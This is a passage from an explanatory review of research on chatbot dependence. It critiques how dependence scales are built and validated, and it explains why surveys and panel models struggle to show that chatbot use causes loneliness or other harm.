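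The link between dependence and wellbeing was close to zero before the analysis controlled for gender, age, grade and amount of use. With those controls, the coefficient was −0.14, and the paper calls dependence a significant negative predictor of wellbeing. This is "predictor" in the statistical sense. The students answered everything in the same survey, so the result does not show that dependence came before lower wellbeing.

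### What the other tests found

The development of LLM-D12 shows how the choice of items can change what a score means. Yankouskaya and colleagues started with 26 items, eight of which were reversed, so that agreement meant less dependence. They first checked whether people who scored as more dependent overall also tended to score higher on each item. Seven items failed, all of them reversed. Removing them made the scale more consistent but took away most of its protection against people's tendency to agree with any statement. The final scale has one reversed item and 11 on which agreement raises the score, so someone with that tendency will look more dependent.

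A two-factor model fitted the remaining items fairly well in a half-sample of 263 people, with a comparative fit index of 0.958 and an RMSEA of 0.076. A single-factor model fitted much worse. Still, the two factors are closely related. Under one of the paper's three tests, they count as distinct if the average variance extracted for each exceeds the square of their correlation. The reliance items passed narrowly, with an average variance extracted of 0.504 against a squared correlation of 0.503.

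The emotional items had a very high alpha (0.91), but two of them are nearly the same: "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" and "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others". Both had loadings above 0.9. The second also combines two claims, so a user who feels less alone but still talks to friends as much as before cannot answer it accurately.

Yankouskaya and colleagues compared scores on the scale with measures of trust in the user's main chatbot, internet addiction, attitudes to AI and enjoyment of thinking. They did not compare them with loneliness or contact with other people, which would be the obvious comparisons for items about companionship. The study included only people who used a chatbot almost daily or depended on one significantly, and their average rating for frequency of use was 8.5 out of 10. This sample is useful for studying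 heavy users, but it provides little evidence of how the scale works among occasional users.

Much of AIDep-22's alpha of 0.87 comes from its length. If its 22 items vary by similar amounts, the average correlation between them is only about 0.23, compared with about 0.63 for the six emotional items of LLM-D12. A correlation of 0.23 is reasonable for a scale meant to cover four dimensions, but it makes a single total score harder to interpret.

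Published accounts of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale disagree about its scoring. Vasiliu describes four answer options, scored from 1 to 4, and a maximum total of 55, but eleven items scored this way can't total more than 44. A maximum of 55 would need five options. Yankouskaya and colleagues also describe a four-point scale. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, give a range of 1 to 4 in their method section but mention a five-point format in their abstract. Four options and a range of 11 to 44 therefore seem more likely. The number of options affects what a score means. A total of 33 is an average answer of 3, which is on the "agree" side of a four-point scale but in the middle of a five-point one.

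The paper on the Turkish version also makes strong claims from weak results. Tiring and İslamoğlu gave the 11 items to 301 adults, about a third of whom reported zero hours of ChatGPT use. They ran the exploratory and confirmatory factor analyses on the same people, which should have made a good fit easier to get. Even so, the comparative fit index was 0.819 and the RMSEA was 0.178, both well outside the usual limits.

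The correlations between items may explain this. Items one to four correlated with each other at 0.44 to 0.65, and items five to ten at 0.62 to 0.82, but items one and two correlated with items five to ten at only 0.20 to 0.37. The scale seems to contain at least two groups of items, and Tiring and İslamoğlu suggest that future studies test a two-factor version. They still conclude in their abstract that the scale is valid and reliable, citing an alpha of 0.91 as part of the evidence.

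### One label, several constructs

A scale's name doesn't reliably show what its items measure. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of "AI dependence" whose items included "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". A single score therefore combines loss of control, an emotional bond and a preference that might be perfectly sensible.

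Researchers disagree about what the eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale measures. Its items include feeling anxious without chatbots, finding it hard to get information without them, keeping them open in the background and preferring them to other people or activities. Dagnino and colleagues class the study that introduced the scale under cognitive reliance, whereas Vasiliu considers it a measure of emotional and behavioural reliance. Yankouskaya and colleagues write that it does not cover the emotional side of dependence, despite the item about anxiety. Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, list excessive trust in chatbots' answers among the things it measures, but none of the eight items mentions trust.

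Vasiliu describes the five-item Dependence on Artificial Intelligence Scale as a measure of perceived need and habitual use. Dagnino and colleagues report that its five components include a wish to maintain an up-to-date image and a fear of becoming obsolete. An office worker who worries that AI will overtake her skills could score high on those components without any attachment to a chatbot. At least five later studies have used the scale, and they don't all define dependence the same way.

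Scales with different labels can also cover largely the same symptoms, so a reader could easily mistake them for measures of separate problems. A six-item scale of "problematic use" that Vasiliu reviews covers preoccupation, loss of control, mood regulation, tolerance, withdrawal and conflict. In several of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues examined, "compulsive use" means preoccupation, tolerance, withdrawal and an inability to stop. Vasiliu also describes a scale of "addiction" to generative AI that covers loss of control, preoccupation and impairment.

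Much of this overlap exists because researchers adapted their questions from scales for social media, smartphones, mobile apps and computers. One study of the companion app Replika included seven items from a scale of fast-food addiction. Vasiliu warns that the reasoning can become circular. If every item describes a symptom of addiction, the answers will look like addiction whatever chatbot use is like. The "friend addiction" questionnaire had the same flaw. Whether high scorers on the AI scales are actually impaired has to be tested separately.

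Studies of "dependence" may disagree partly because their questionnaires cover different things. Among the 200 Paraguayan students in the study by Barrios and colleagues, scores on the eight-item scale correlated only 0.07 with anxiety and 0.10 with depressive symptoms. On the Conversational AI Dependence Scale, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.43. The countries and the measures of anxiety and depression also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the items alone. Still, averaging the two sets of results would combine a scale about life problems with one mostly about need and habit.

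The Paraguayan sample also had a floor effect, a clustering of answers at the lowest score that hides differences between people. On every item, 31 to 42 per cent of the students chose "strongly disagree". Most used chatbots mainly for coursework, and only 5 per cent said they used them mainly for emotional support.

### The wider field

Dagnino and colleagues searched two large databases in July 2025 and found 37 studies of problematic AI use that met their criteria. They sorted the definitions into three groups: addiction or compulsive use, excessive reliance on AI for thinking, and psychological or emotional dependence. Eight studies gave no explicit definition. The reviewers then examined the questionnaire items they could obtain and checked whether each study had measured what it defined.

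The questionnaire items often did not match the problem as the study defined it. Of the six studies that defined the problem as emotional dependence, one used items mainly about emotional attachment, four used items about addiction-like symptoms, and the reviewers could not assign the last to a single category. Of the seven that defined it as excessive reliance for thinking, only two used items mainly about such reliance. Studies of addiction or compulsive use matched more often, but fewer than half of the 15 that the reviewers could compare used only matching items. Researchers may therefore report that emotional dependence is associated with depression when their items were about being unable to stop.

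Dagnino and colleagues responded by regrouping the results according to the content of the questionnaire items. Scores for addiction-like dependence were then consistently related to depression and social anxiety, and scores for emotional attachment were consistently related to loneliness and an anxious attachment style. This grouping is a better guide to the field than the studies' own labels, although the emotional attachment group contained only three studies. Regrouping also cannot separate the results of a scale that combines several kinds of item in one total score.

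The samples were narrow too. University or college students took part in 20 of the 37 studies, and 17 studies came from China. Students have good reasons to use chatbots heavily for essays and exams, so an item about needing a chatbot before starting work may mean something different for them than for a retired person who talks to a companion app every night. The study with 5,855 participants tested whether its five emotional items work the same way across sexes and school stages, but this doesn't show whether they do for older adults or users of companion apps.

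Nearly all 37 studies relied on surveys, and most collected answers only once. A single survey cannot show whether a person's score rises as that person becomes more dependent. Some developers have retested the same people. Kasturiratna and Hartanto report high test-retest reliability for the AI Attachment Scale, and *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* describes retesting 100 university students after four weeks. These retests show that scores are stable when little has changed between tests. To find out whether scores also change with dependence, researchers would have to test people whose dependence is known to have grown or faded, and they would need evidence of that change from something other than the scale itself.

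## Does a high dependence score mean that a person is being harmed?

A woman who thinks about her companion app all day and has stopped seeing her friends can get the same high score on a dependence scale as a man who thinks about ChatGPT all day because he writes software with it. Critics of the new scales argue that the items can't be used to distinguish between these two cases. Other researchers reply that some users plainly say chatbots have damaged their lives.

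### The case against "ChatGPT addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue against treating intensive or habitual chatbot use as an addiction. They count at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. They also see a historical pattern in which a technology spreads suddenly, the public becomes alarmed, and researchers begin to describe everyday behaviour as a disease. In their view, nobody should call a behaviour addictive without convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, meaning damage to a person's ability to work, study or keep up relationships. They conclude that research on chatbots has not supplied this evidence, and they warn of unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

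Criteria borrowed from drug addiction can mean something different when applied to a tool. A drinker who needs more and more alcohol for the same effect has developed tolerance, but someone who used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day in January and two hours a day in June may simply have learned what it can do. Salience has the same problem, since a programmer who works with an AI assistant has to think about it for much of the day. Conflict and relapse are closer to harm, because they involve damage to other parts of life and failed attempts to cut down. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction for two social media scales in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*.

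A total score doesn't show this difference. One common rule for the six-item Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale classes people as addicted if they answer 3 or more out of 5 on at least four items. A user could meet it by answering 3 on salience, tolerance, mood modification and withdrawal, and giving the lowest possible answer on conflict and relapse. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises a related concern about the main social media questionnaires. Researchers use the single total from these questionnaires both to classify individuals and to estimate how common the problem is.

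The critics' claim about the questionnaire items is more durable than their claim that evidence of impairment is missing. The second claim described the research of early 2025, and new studies could overturn it.

### The word-substitution test

The "friend addiction" questionnaire of Satchell and colleagues also tests whether addiction items identify a disorder, because it shows how many people would qualify as addicted to spending time with friends, which nobody considers a disorder. Its 37 items, such as "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends", came from four scales of Facebook and social media use.

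The questionnaire passed the kind of test that developers of addiction scales use as evidence that a scale is valid. People who had spent more hours with friends in the past week scored higher on all three factors, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.39. Higher scorers also reported more risky behaviour of several kinds.

Satchell and colleagues then applied two cut-offs that earlier researchers had used for social media. Under the lenient one, a person counted as an addict if they answered 3 or higher, out of 5, on at least 19 of the 37 items, and 558 of the 807 participants (69 per cent) met it. The strict cut-off required an answer of 3 or higher on every item, and only five people (0.62 per cent) met it. The same answers therefore produced addiction rates that differed more than a hundredfold. The average participant gave 22 answers of 3 or higher, so a person with a typical social life would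 exceed the lenient cut-off.

The 69 per cent figure is a somewhat unfair basis for judging the original Bergen scale. On that scale, 3 lies midway between "very rarely" and "very often", so a person who chooses it is reporting a symptom that occurs at least now and then. On the friendship questionnaire, a 3 meant "neither agree nor disagree".

The averages for the three factors are more informative than the headline figure. Items about thinking of friends and wanting to see them averaged 3.34, while items about disruption, such as lost sleep or neglected studies, averaged 2.37. The test therefore casts more doubt on items about preoccupation than on items about disruption.

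The test also cannot show that chatbot addiction doesn't exist. One of the four social media scales was adapted from a scale of alcohol craving. Items about craving alcohol would look just as absurd with "friends" in place of alcohol, yet alcohol addiction is real. The test does show that a high score alone doesn't establish a disorder. For alcohol, researchers can justify inferring a disorder from a high score by comparing scores with diagnoses that clinicians made by other means. Developers of chatbot scales can't make that comparison, because no manual of psychiatric diagnoses recognises a disorder of chatbot use.

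Satchell and colleagues worked with social media items, but their result is directly relevant to chatbots. Dagnino and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, and four of those studies used a version of the Bergen scale.

### Accounts from people who call themselves addicted

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) answer the critics with accounts from users. They searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments about addictive chatbot use, written between the release of ChatGPT and April 2025, and found 794 entries. After coders disagreed in an early round about general remarks on addiction, the team kept only the 334 entries whose writers described their own addictive use.

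The writers reported symptoms in 197 of these entries. Salience was the most common, at 55 per cent of the 197. Conflict with other activities appeared in 32 per cent, relapse in 23 per cent, withdrawal in 19 per cent and mood modification in 14 per cent. One person spent whole days on role-play stories and neglected schoolwork. Another repeatedly deleted a chatbot account but could not stop using the chatbot. Of 28 entries that rated attempts to cut down or quit, 15 described the attempt as unhelpful.

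These accounts are evidence that some people experience impairment or loss of control. A student who falls behind at school and cannot stop despite trying has a problem, whatever it is called. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers, all copies of one idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly figures and leave out romantic themes, and he improved over the next ten days.

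We can't tell from either source how common such cases are. Shen and colleagues looked for people who already described themselves as addicted, using search terms such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so their percentages can't be generalized to all chatbot users. They also coded symptoms using the standard list from addiction theory, so it is less impressive that the accounts matched that list. Nobody checked the writers' grades, jobs or relationships, or how long their problems lasted.

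Shen and colleagues' findings partly support the critics on the choice of items. The symptom their users mentioned most was salience, which Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues reject as an indicator of problematic social media use. Users did not describe tolerance in its usual sense. Instead, they described having more conversations at once and using chatbots for a wider range of tasks. An item about needing more time would miss this.

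The study also used no questionnaire, so although its findings are evidence of harm, they can't show whether people with these problems would score high on any of the scales. Some psychiatrists still favour the addiction framework. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes it for intensive chatbot use, but it is a viewpoint article and doesn't test a scale.

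### People who feel dependent but disagree with the items

Dependence questionnaires may miss people who have a problem, as well as raise false alarms. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they considered themselves dependent on AI, and also answered items from several published scales. The study compared the 74 who somewhat or strongly agreed that they were dependent with the other 216.

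The table lists some of the items in shortened form. The correlations are Spearman correlations, which measure how well two rankings of the same people agree.

| Item | Correlation with self-described dependence | Median, dependent group | Median, other participants | Highest possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always need chatbots to be available | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Uneasy, anxious or upset without them | 0.46 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
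| Fully absorbed when using them | 0.46 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rely on them too much | 0.44 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Emotionally dependent on them | 0.39 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Hard to control use | 0.34 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Use interferes with other activities | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Tried and failed to cut down | 0.27 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Use has damaged relationships | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

All the correlations are positive, so people who felt more dependent tended to give higher answers. But their answers were higher only relative to other people's. Judging by the medians, even people who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the items. Their median answer to the item about relying too much, for example, was 2 out of 4. A researcher who counted only agreement as a sign of dependence would find very little of it in this group. The exception is absorption, which had a median of 3 out of 4, but people can become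 absorbed in almost anything they enjoy.

The items closest to harm had the weakest correlations. This is partly a floor effect, since scores bunched at the bottom of the scale limit how strongly an item can correlate with anything. The low scores also suggest that most of the 74 participants were not suffering the kind of damage that addiction scales cover. A minority may have been, because the median would still be 1 if as many as 36 of them had reported some interference with other activities.

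Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales do not match how young adults experience dependence. Their participants wrote about using chatbots constantly, saving effort, and handing over learning, decisions and emotional problems. One student had depended completely on AI to pass a mathematics class. A programmer noticed their coding skills fading, and another participant felt almost helpless facing a new problem without a chatbot. The symptom items in the table do not ask about lost skill or confidence. If these losses are real, a scale that measures withdrawal and craving will give low scores to some people whom chatbots are harming, because someone can lose the ability to write an essay without feeling distressed about the chatbot.

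Yet self-described dependence is a poor standard for judging the scales. It correlated 0.53 with frequency of use, more strongly than with any of the symptom items, and 0.50 with an interest in using chatbots in daily life. Some participants may have called themselves dependent just because they used chatbots often and liked them. The survey question about dependent behaviour included the example of people being "dependent" on glasses to see, to avoid suggesting that all dependence is bad. Someone who understood the word that way could truthfully report strong dependence and no damage, and a low score on the scales would be correct.

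The 74 probably include both kinds of people, and the survey cannot separate them. Milton and colleagues did not test anyone's skills, so the fading abilities are also self-reported. They removed overlapping items and judged scores by whether they fell on the "disagree" side, not by published cut-offs. Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for companionship, so the mismatch may be smaller among users of companion apps, for whom emotional items are more relevant.

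### What an outside criterion would have to be

Comparing a questionnaire with another self-report cannot show which is right. Researchers need a criterion that does not depend on the scale, and the two sides largely agree on what it should include. The critics require impaired control, distress and impairment. Vasiliu proposes four provisional signs: failed attempts to cut down; impairment at work, in study or socially; reliance on the chatbot to manage emotions; and continued use despite known harm. The third is the weakest sign, because people also manage their emotions by listening to music or taking a walk.

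Gaming disorder is a useful precedent. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 disease classification requires impaired control, growing priority for gaming over other activities, and continuation despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months. The DSM-5 lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder and requires at least five within 12 months. A similar time requirement for chatbots would exclude someone who uses a new app intensely for three weeks and then loses interest.

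To test a dependence scale, researchers could give it to several hundred users, then have clinicians interview people with high, middling and low scores without knowing who scored what. Low scorers would have to be included to find cases of harm the scale missed. Clinicians would ask for concrete examples of damage, when it began and what else might explain it. Researchers could confirm impairment with grades, attendance records and reports from partners or friends, and check usage records to see whether an attempt to cut down had failed. A second interview a year later would show whether the problem had lasted.

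Each of these checks has gaps, so researchers would need several. A user who has never tried to stop has no failed attempts to report. A student's marks can fall because of illness. Someone may use a chatbot for six hours a day because their employer requires it.

No scale of chatbot dependence appears to have passed a test of this kind. Vasiliu says the current evidence lacks clinical correlates, and only one of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed used an observation rubric. Correlations with depression scales can't replace such a test, because the same person usually answered both questionnaires at the same time. A survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, which Vasiliu summarises, comes somewhat closer because it found that students with higher addiction scores did worse on academic measures. But struggling students may turn to chatbots more, and poor marks alone do not establish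 loss of control.

A scale could also measure dependence well without measuring harm. Vasiliu defines dependence as psychological reliance, with frequent use and a perceived need, and says it does not necessarily involve loss of control or clear impairment.

### What a prevalence figure can hide

Researchers nevertheless use dependence scales to estimate how many people have a problem. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17 per cent were dependent on AI at first and 24 per cent a semester later, and reports addictive patterns in 33 per cent of the Zimbabwean students. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76 per cent showed "light to moderate dependence". The studies differ in their populations, questionnaires and cut-offs, and the friendship study shows how much a cut-off alone can change the result.

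The share of people above a cut-off depends on three quantities. One is the true prevalence of the problem. Another is the scale's sensitivity, the share of people with the problem who score above the cut-off. The last is its specificity, the share of people without the problem who score below it. They combine as follows:

share above the cut-off = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

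Suppose that 3 per cent of a group of teenagers have a real problem, and that a scale has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 85 per cent. The share of teenagers who score above the cut-off is 0.80 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.97, or about 17 per cent. If instead 20 per cent have the problem, and the scale has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 99 per cent, the share is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80, again about 17 per cent.

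A survey that reports 17 per cent could therefore reflect either a rare problem or a common one. To tell which, researchers need to know the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity, which they can measure only by comparing its results with an outside criterion. Among teenagers who score above the cut-off, about one in seven has the problem in the first group, compared with about 19 in 20 in the second.

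## What would show that the chatbot caused a worse score?

Suppose that users of a companion app score higher than other people on a loneliness scale that really does measure loneliness. The app may still have nothing to do with it, since its users might have been just as lonely without it. The gap between the two groups' averages has two parts:

users' average − non-users' average = effect of the app on users + (users' average without the app − non-users' average)

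Suppose chatbot users average 18 on a scale from 0 to 30, where higher is worse, and non-users average 14. If the users would have averaged 17 without the chatbot, it caused one point of the four-point gap, and the other three would have existed anyway. A survey can measure the 18 and the 14 but not the 17, so it can't show how much of the gap is harm from the chatbot.

### Rival explanations

Chatbot users may have worse scores because lonely people are more likely to turn to chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults over 12 months and found that people who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI,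 while dependence did not predict worse mental health. Repeated surveys help to establish which came first, but someone whose loneliness is already deepening may download an app in March and be lonelier in June for reasons that predate the app. Random assignment addresses this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the app, lonely people are equally likely to end up in either group, and the group without the app shows what scores would have been without it.

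The coin toss also balances the groups for life events that lead to both chatbot use and distress. A man whose marriage ends may start talking to a chatbot that week and feel terrible for months, but he might have felt as bad without it. In a large trial, marriages will end at about the same rate in both groups. In a survey, researchers can only ask about such events and adjust for the answers. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves, new relationships and becoming a parent, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Any such list will omit some events, such as a quarrel with a sister.

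Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but people can then drop out unevenly. For example, each group might have 100 people, 20 of whom become lonelier by half a point for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, while the other 80 don't change. If everyone in the comparison group answers the last survey, its average loneliness score rises by 0.10. If 15 of the 20 lonelier people in the chatbot group have stopped answering, the average rise among the remaining 85 is only 0.03, and the chatbot appears to protect people from loneliness.

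The remedy is to keep surveying everyone, including people who quit the chatbot, and to make the study equally demanding for both groups. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, attempted this in a trial where one group gave up AI assistants for two weeks. The comparison group gave them up for one day, partly to keep dropout similar, but 85.9 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey, against 74.3 per cent of the one-day group. The bonus for abstaining was $80 for the two-week group and $5.71 for the one-day group, which may explain the difference. Researchers can adjust statistically for missing answers, but the usual methods assume that people who left resemble those who stayed and had given similar answers. That assumption fails if people left because they had got worse since their last survey.

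Participants may also guess the aim of a study and answer accordingly. Drug trials use a placebo to prevent this, but participants in a chatbot study know whether they are using a chatbot. The best substitute is a comparison group with a task that seems as likely to help or harm as the chatbot. The trial in which students texted a stranger every day also had a group that talked to a supportive chatbot and one that wrote in a journal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. If the comparison group had done nothing, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with a benefit that came from having a daily task and expecting it to help. Zhao and colleagues chose their one-day comparison partly for this reason, though people who give up AI for two weeks probably expect more to change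 than people who give it up for a day. Researchers can reduce the problem further by measuring outcomes that expectations are less likely to influence, such as phone records of calls to friends.

In many surveys, people report their chatbot use and their distress in one sitting, so their mood can affect both answers. Someone having a bad day may remember more evenings with the chatbot and also feel more alone. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* reports that two statistical checks suggested this kind of bias was not the main source of its results, but could not fully exclude it. A better study would get chatbot use from the company's records, and would ask users about their wellbeing on a different day or ask a friend or partner about it. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use and later wellbeing in the same follow-up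 survey of Character.AI users, so a passing mood could have affected both. With random assignment, mood cannot affect the experimenter's record of who got the chatbot, but it can still affect the loneliness score.

### Why adjusting for an earlier score is not enough

In most surveys, researchers can't assign people to heavy or light chatbot use, so they measure loneliness at the start, called the baseline, and compare heavy and light users who had the same baseline score. This only partly solves the problem that lonely people use chatbots more.

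A heavy chatbot user and a light user might both score 18 on a loneliness questionnaire, even though heavy users average 20 and light users 16. Because every score includes some random error, the heavy user's score is probably a little too low and the light user's a little too high. If reliability is 0.8 within each group, the best predictions for their next scores are 20 − 0.8 × 2 = 18.4 for the heavy user and 16 + 0.8 × 2 = 17.6 for the light user. We would therefore expect a gap of 0.8 points even if neither became more or less lonely. Statisticians call this drift towards a group's average regression to the mean.

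A short calculation gives the size of the false effect. Assume the following:

- Each person's true loneliness, T, is the same in both surveys and has an SD of 1.
- Chatbot use, U, also has an SD of 1. It correlates r with T and has no effect on it.
- The baseline score is B = T + error, and the follow-up score is F = T + another error. The errors are unrelated to T, to U and to each other.
- The baseline scale has reliability ρ, the share of the variance of B that comes from T. Since T has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 1/ρ.

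The researcher predicts F from U and B together, using linear regression. The coefficient for use then depends only on the part of use that the baseline score cannot predict, which we can call leftover use. It equals the covariance of leftover use with F, divided by the variance of leftover use. (Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. For two quantities with an SD of 1, it is their correlation.)

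The error in B is unrelated to use, so the covariance of U and B is r. Dividing this covariance by the variance of B gives rρ, the slope for predicting use from the baseline score, so leftover use is U − rρB.

Its variance is the variance of U minus the part that B predicts:

1 − (rρ)² × (1/ρ) = 1 − ρr²

The covariance of U and F is r. The covariance of B and F is 1, because all they share is T. The covariance of leftover use with F is therefore:

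r − rρ × 1 = r(1 − ρ)

Dividing the second result by the first gives the coefficient:

false effect of use = r(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρr²)

With r = 0.3 and ρ = 0.8, the coefficient is 0.06 / 0.928, or about 0.065. Each extra SD of chatbot use predicts loneliness at follow-up that is higher by 0.065 SD of true loneliness, even though the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Without adjustment the coefficient would be 0.3, so adjusting removes almost four-fifths of the false effect. The general two-predictor formula in *The Spurious Prospective Associations Model (SPAM)* (Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne, 2025) gives the same figure after unit conversion.

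| Reliability of the baseline score | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.127 | 0.235 |
| 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.065 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cronbach's alpha often overestimates ρ here. A bad morning raises the answers to all the items together, so alpha includes its effect in the true score, even though that effect is gone by the next survey. The correlation between two rounds of the survey is a better estimate. Maher and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 for the three-item loneliness scale, and using that value for ρ would raise the false effect to 0.09.

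The coefficient also depends on the assumption about errors. If people report their use in the follow-up survey, their mood that day can affect both the reported use and the follow-up score. A covariance of only 0.05 between reported use and the error in F raises the coefficient to (0.06 + 0.05) / 0.928, or about 0.12. If they report their use in the baseline survey instead, the same covariance with the error in the baseline score lowers the coefficient to about 0.02.

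A larger sample makes a spurious effect more likely to reach statistical significance. With r = 0.3 and ρ = 0.8, a survey of 200 people would find a significant effect of use about a quarter of the time, and a survey of 1,000 people about 84 per cent of the time. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Over 120 days, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 runs of the simulation with the heat ratings, ice cream sales seemed to predict pool deaths 92 per cent of the time.

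Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate random measurement error and adjust for it. These models can correct the baseline score if the researcher has a sound estimate of its reliability, but they don't correct for events the study didn't measure, such as a divorce.

Sorjonen and colleagues propose running the regression backwards, which needs no new data. If loneliness increases social anxiety, then among people who end up equally anxious, those who were lonelier at the start should have begun with less anxiety. In eight studies with 3,703 participants, loneliness predicted later anxiety with a coefficient of 0.12 after adjustment for earlier anxiety. But the backward coefficient was also positive, at 0.35, when a real effect should have made it negative. The same check would be easy to run on chatbot surveys, but it can't rule out a small effect, because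 the spurious positive coefficient can outweigh a small negative one. In the example with r = 0.3 and a reliability of 0.8 in both surveys, a real effect would have to exceed about 0.08 to make the backward coefficient negative.

### Cross-lagged models

With several rounds of data, researchers often test both directions at once. The cross-lagged panel model consists of two regressions:

loneliness now = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use + error

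use now = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness + error

The cross-lagged coefficients are b and d. A positive b means that heavier users were later lonelier than their earlier loneliness predicted, and a positive d means that lonelier people later used chatbots more than their earlier use predicted. But b can be positive even if chatbots do no harm. The first equation repeats the baseline adjustment, so in its basic form the model produces the same false effect when scores contain random error.

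The model also assumes that people don't differ in any lasting way beyond what their previous scores carry forward. *A better cross-lagged panel model, from Hamaker et al. (2015)* (2017) quotes the assumption as "no trait-like individual differences that endure". This is implausible for loneliness, since some people are lonelier than others for decades. *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) shows that when such differences exist, the model can be wrong about whether an effect exists, which variable has the stronger effect on the other, and whether the effect is positive or negative.

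Their alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, splits each score into three parts:

score = average for that round + the person's usual difference from the average + deviation in that round

The cross-lagged regressions then use only the deviations. Suppose one man usually scores 20 for loneliness and uses a chatbot for ten hours a week, while another usually scores 12 and uses it for one. The regressions test whether the first man scores above his usual 20 after a period in which he used the chatbot for 14 hours a week, and they ignore the difference between the two men.

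Researchers need at least three rounds to separate a person's usual level from a deviation from it, so they can't use the model on the two-round survey by Zhang and colleagues. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites work showing that small samples can give unstable results with fewer than four rounds. The model also assumes that each person's usual level stays fixed during the study, that the time between rounds fits how quickly the effect occurs, and that nothing else that changes over time affects both chatbot use and loneliness.

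That last assumption is the weakest. In *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulations in which two measured variables never influenced each other. The model still produced positive cross-lagged effects whenever a shared state, such as bullying or conflict with parents, influenced both variables and carried over from one round to the next. A slow divorce that affected both loneliness and chatbot use would produce the same spurious effect. Subtracting each person's usual levels wouldn't remove it, because the divorce shifts people away from those levels.

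The same paper reanalysed three yearly surveys of 1,856 Dutch teenagers. Higher self-esteem than usual predicted less emotional eating a year later, with a coefficient of −0.12. The backward coefficient was also −0.12, but a real protective effect should have made it positive.

*The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) reports that some researchers still defend the older model on the grounds that many psychological theories concern lasting differences between people. Their argument is reasonable when the question is slow harm. If two years with a companion app had made someone permanently lonelier before the first survey, the random-intercept model would treat that loneliness as her usual level and remove it. A coefficient near zero in that model is therefore weak evidence that long-term use is safe. The older model keeps that loneliness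 in its estimate but mixes it with every other reason heavy users might be lonely, so it can't identify the harm either.

### Self-chosen use inside a randomized trial

In a randomized trial, only comparisons between the randomly assigned groups have causal status. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT under one of nine conditions for four weeks. The conditions combined three ways of interacting (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three types of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Participants chose how much time to spend with the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revised account of the trial, reports no significant differences between the assigned conditions, but consistently worse outcomes among people who voluntarily used the chatbot more.

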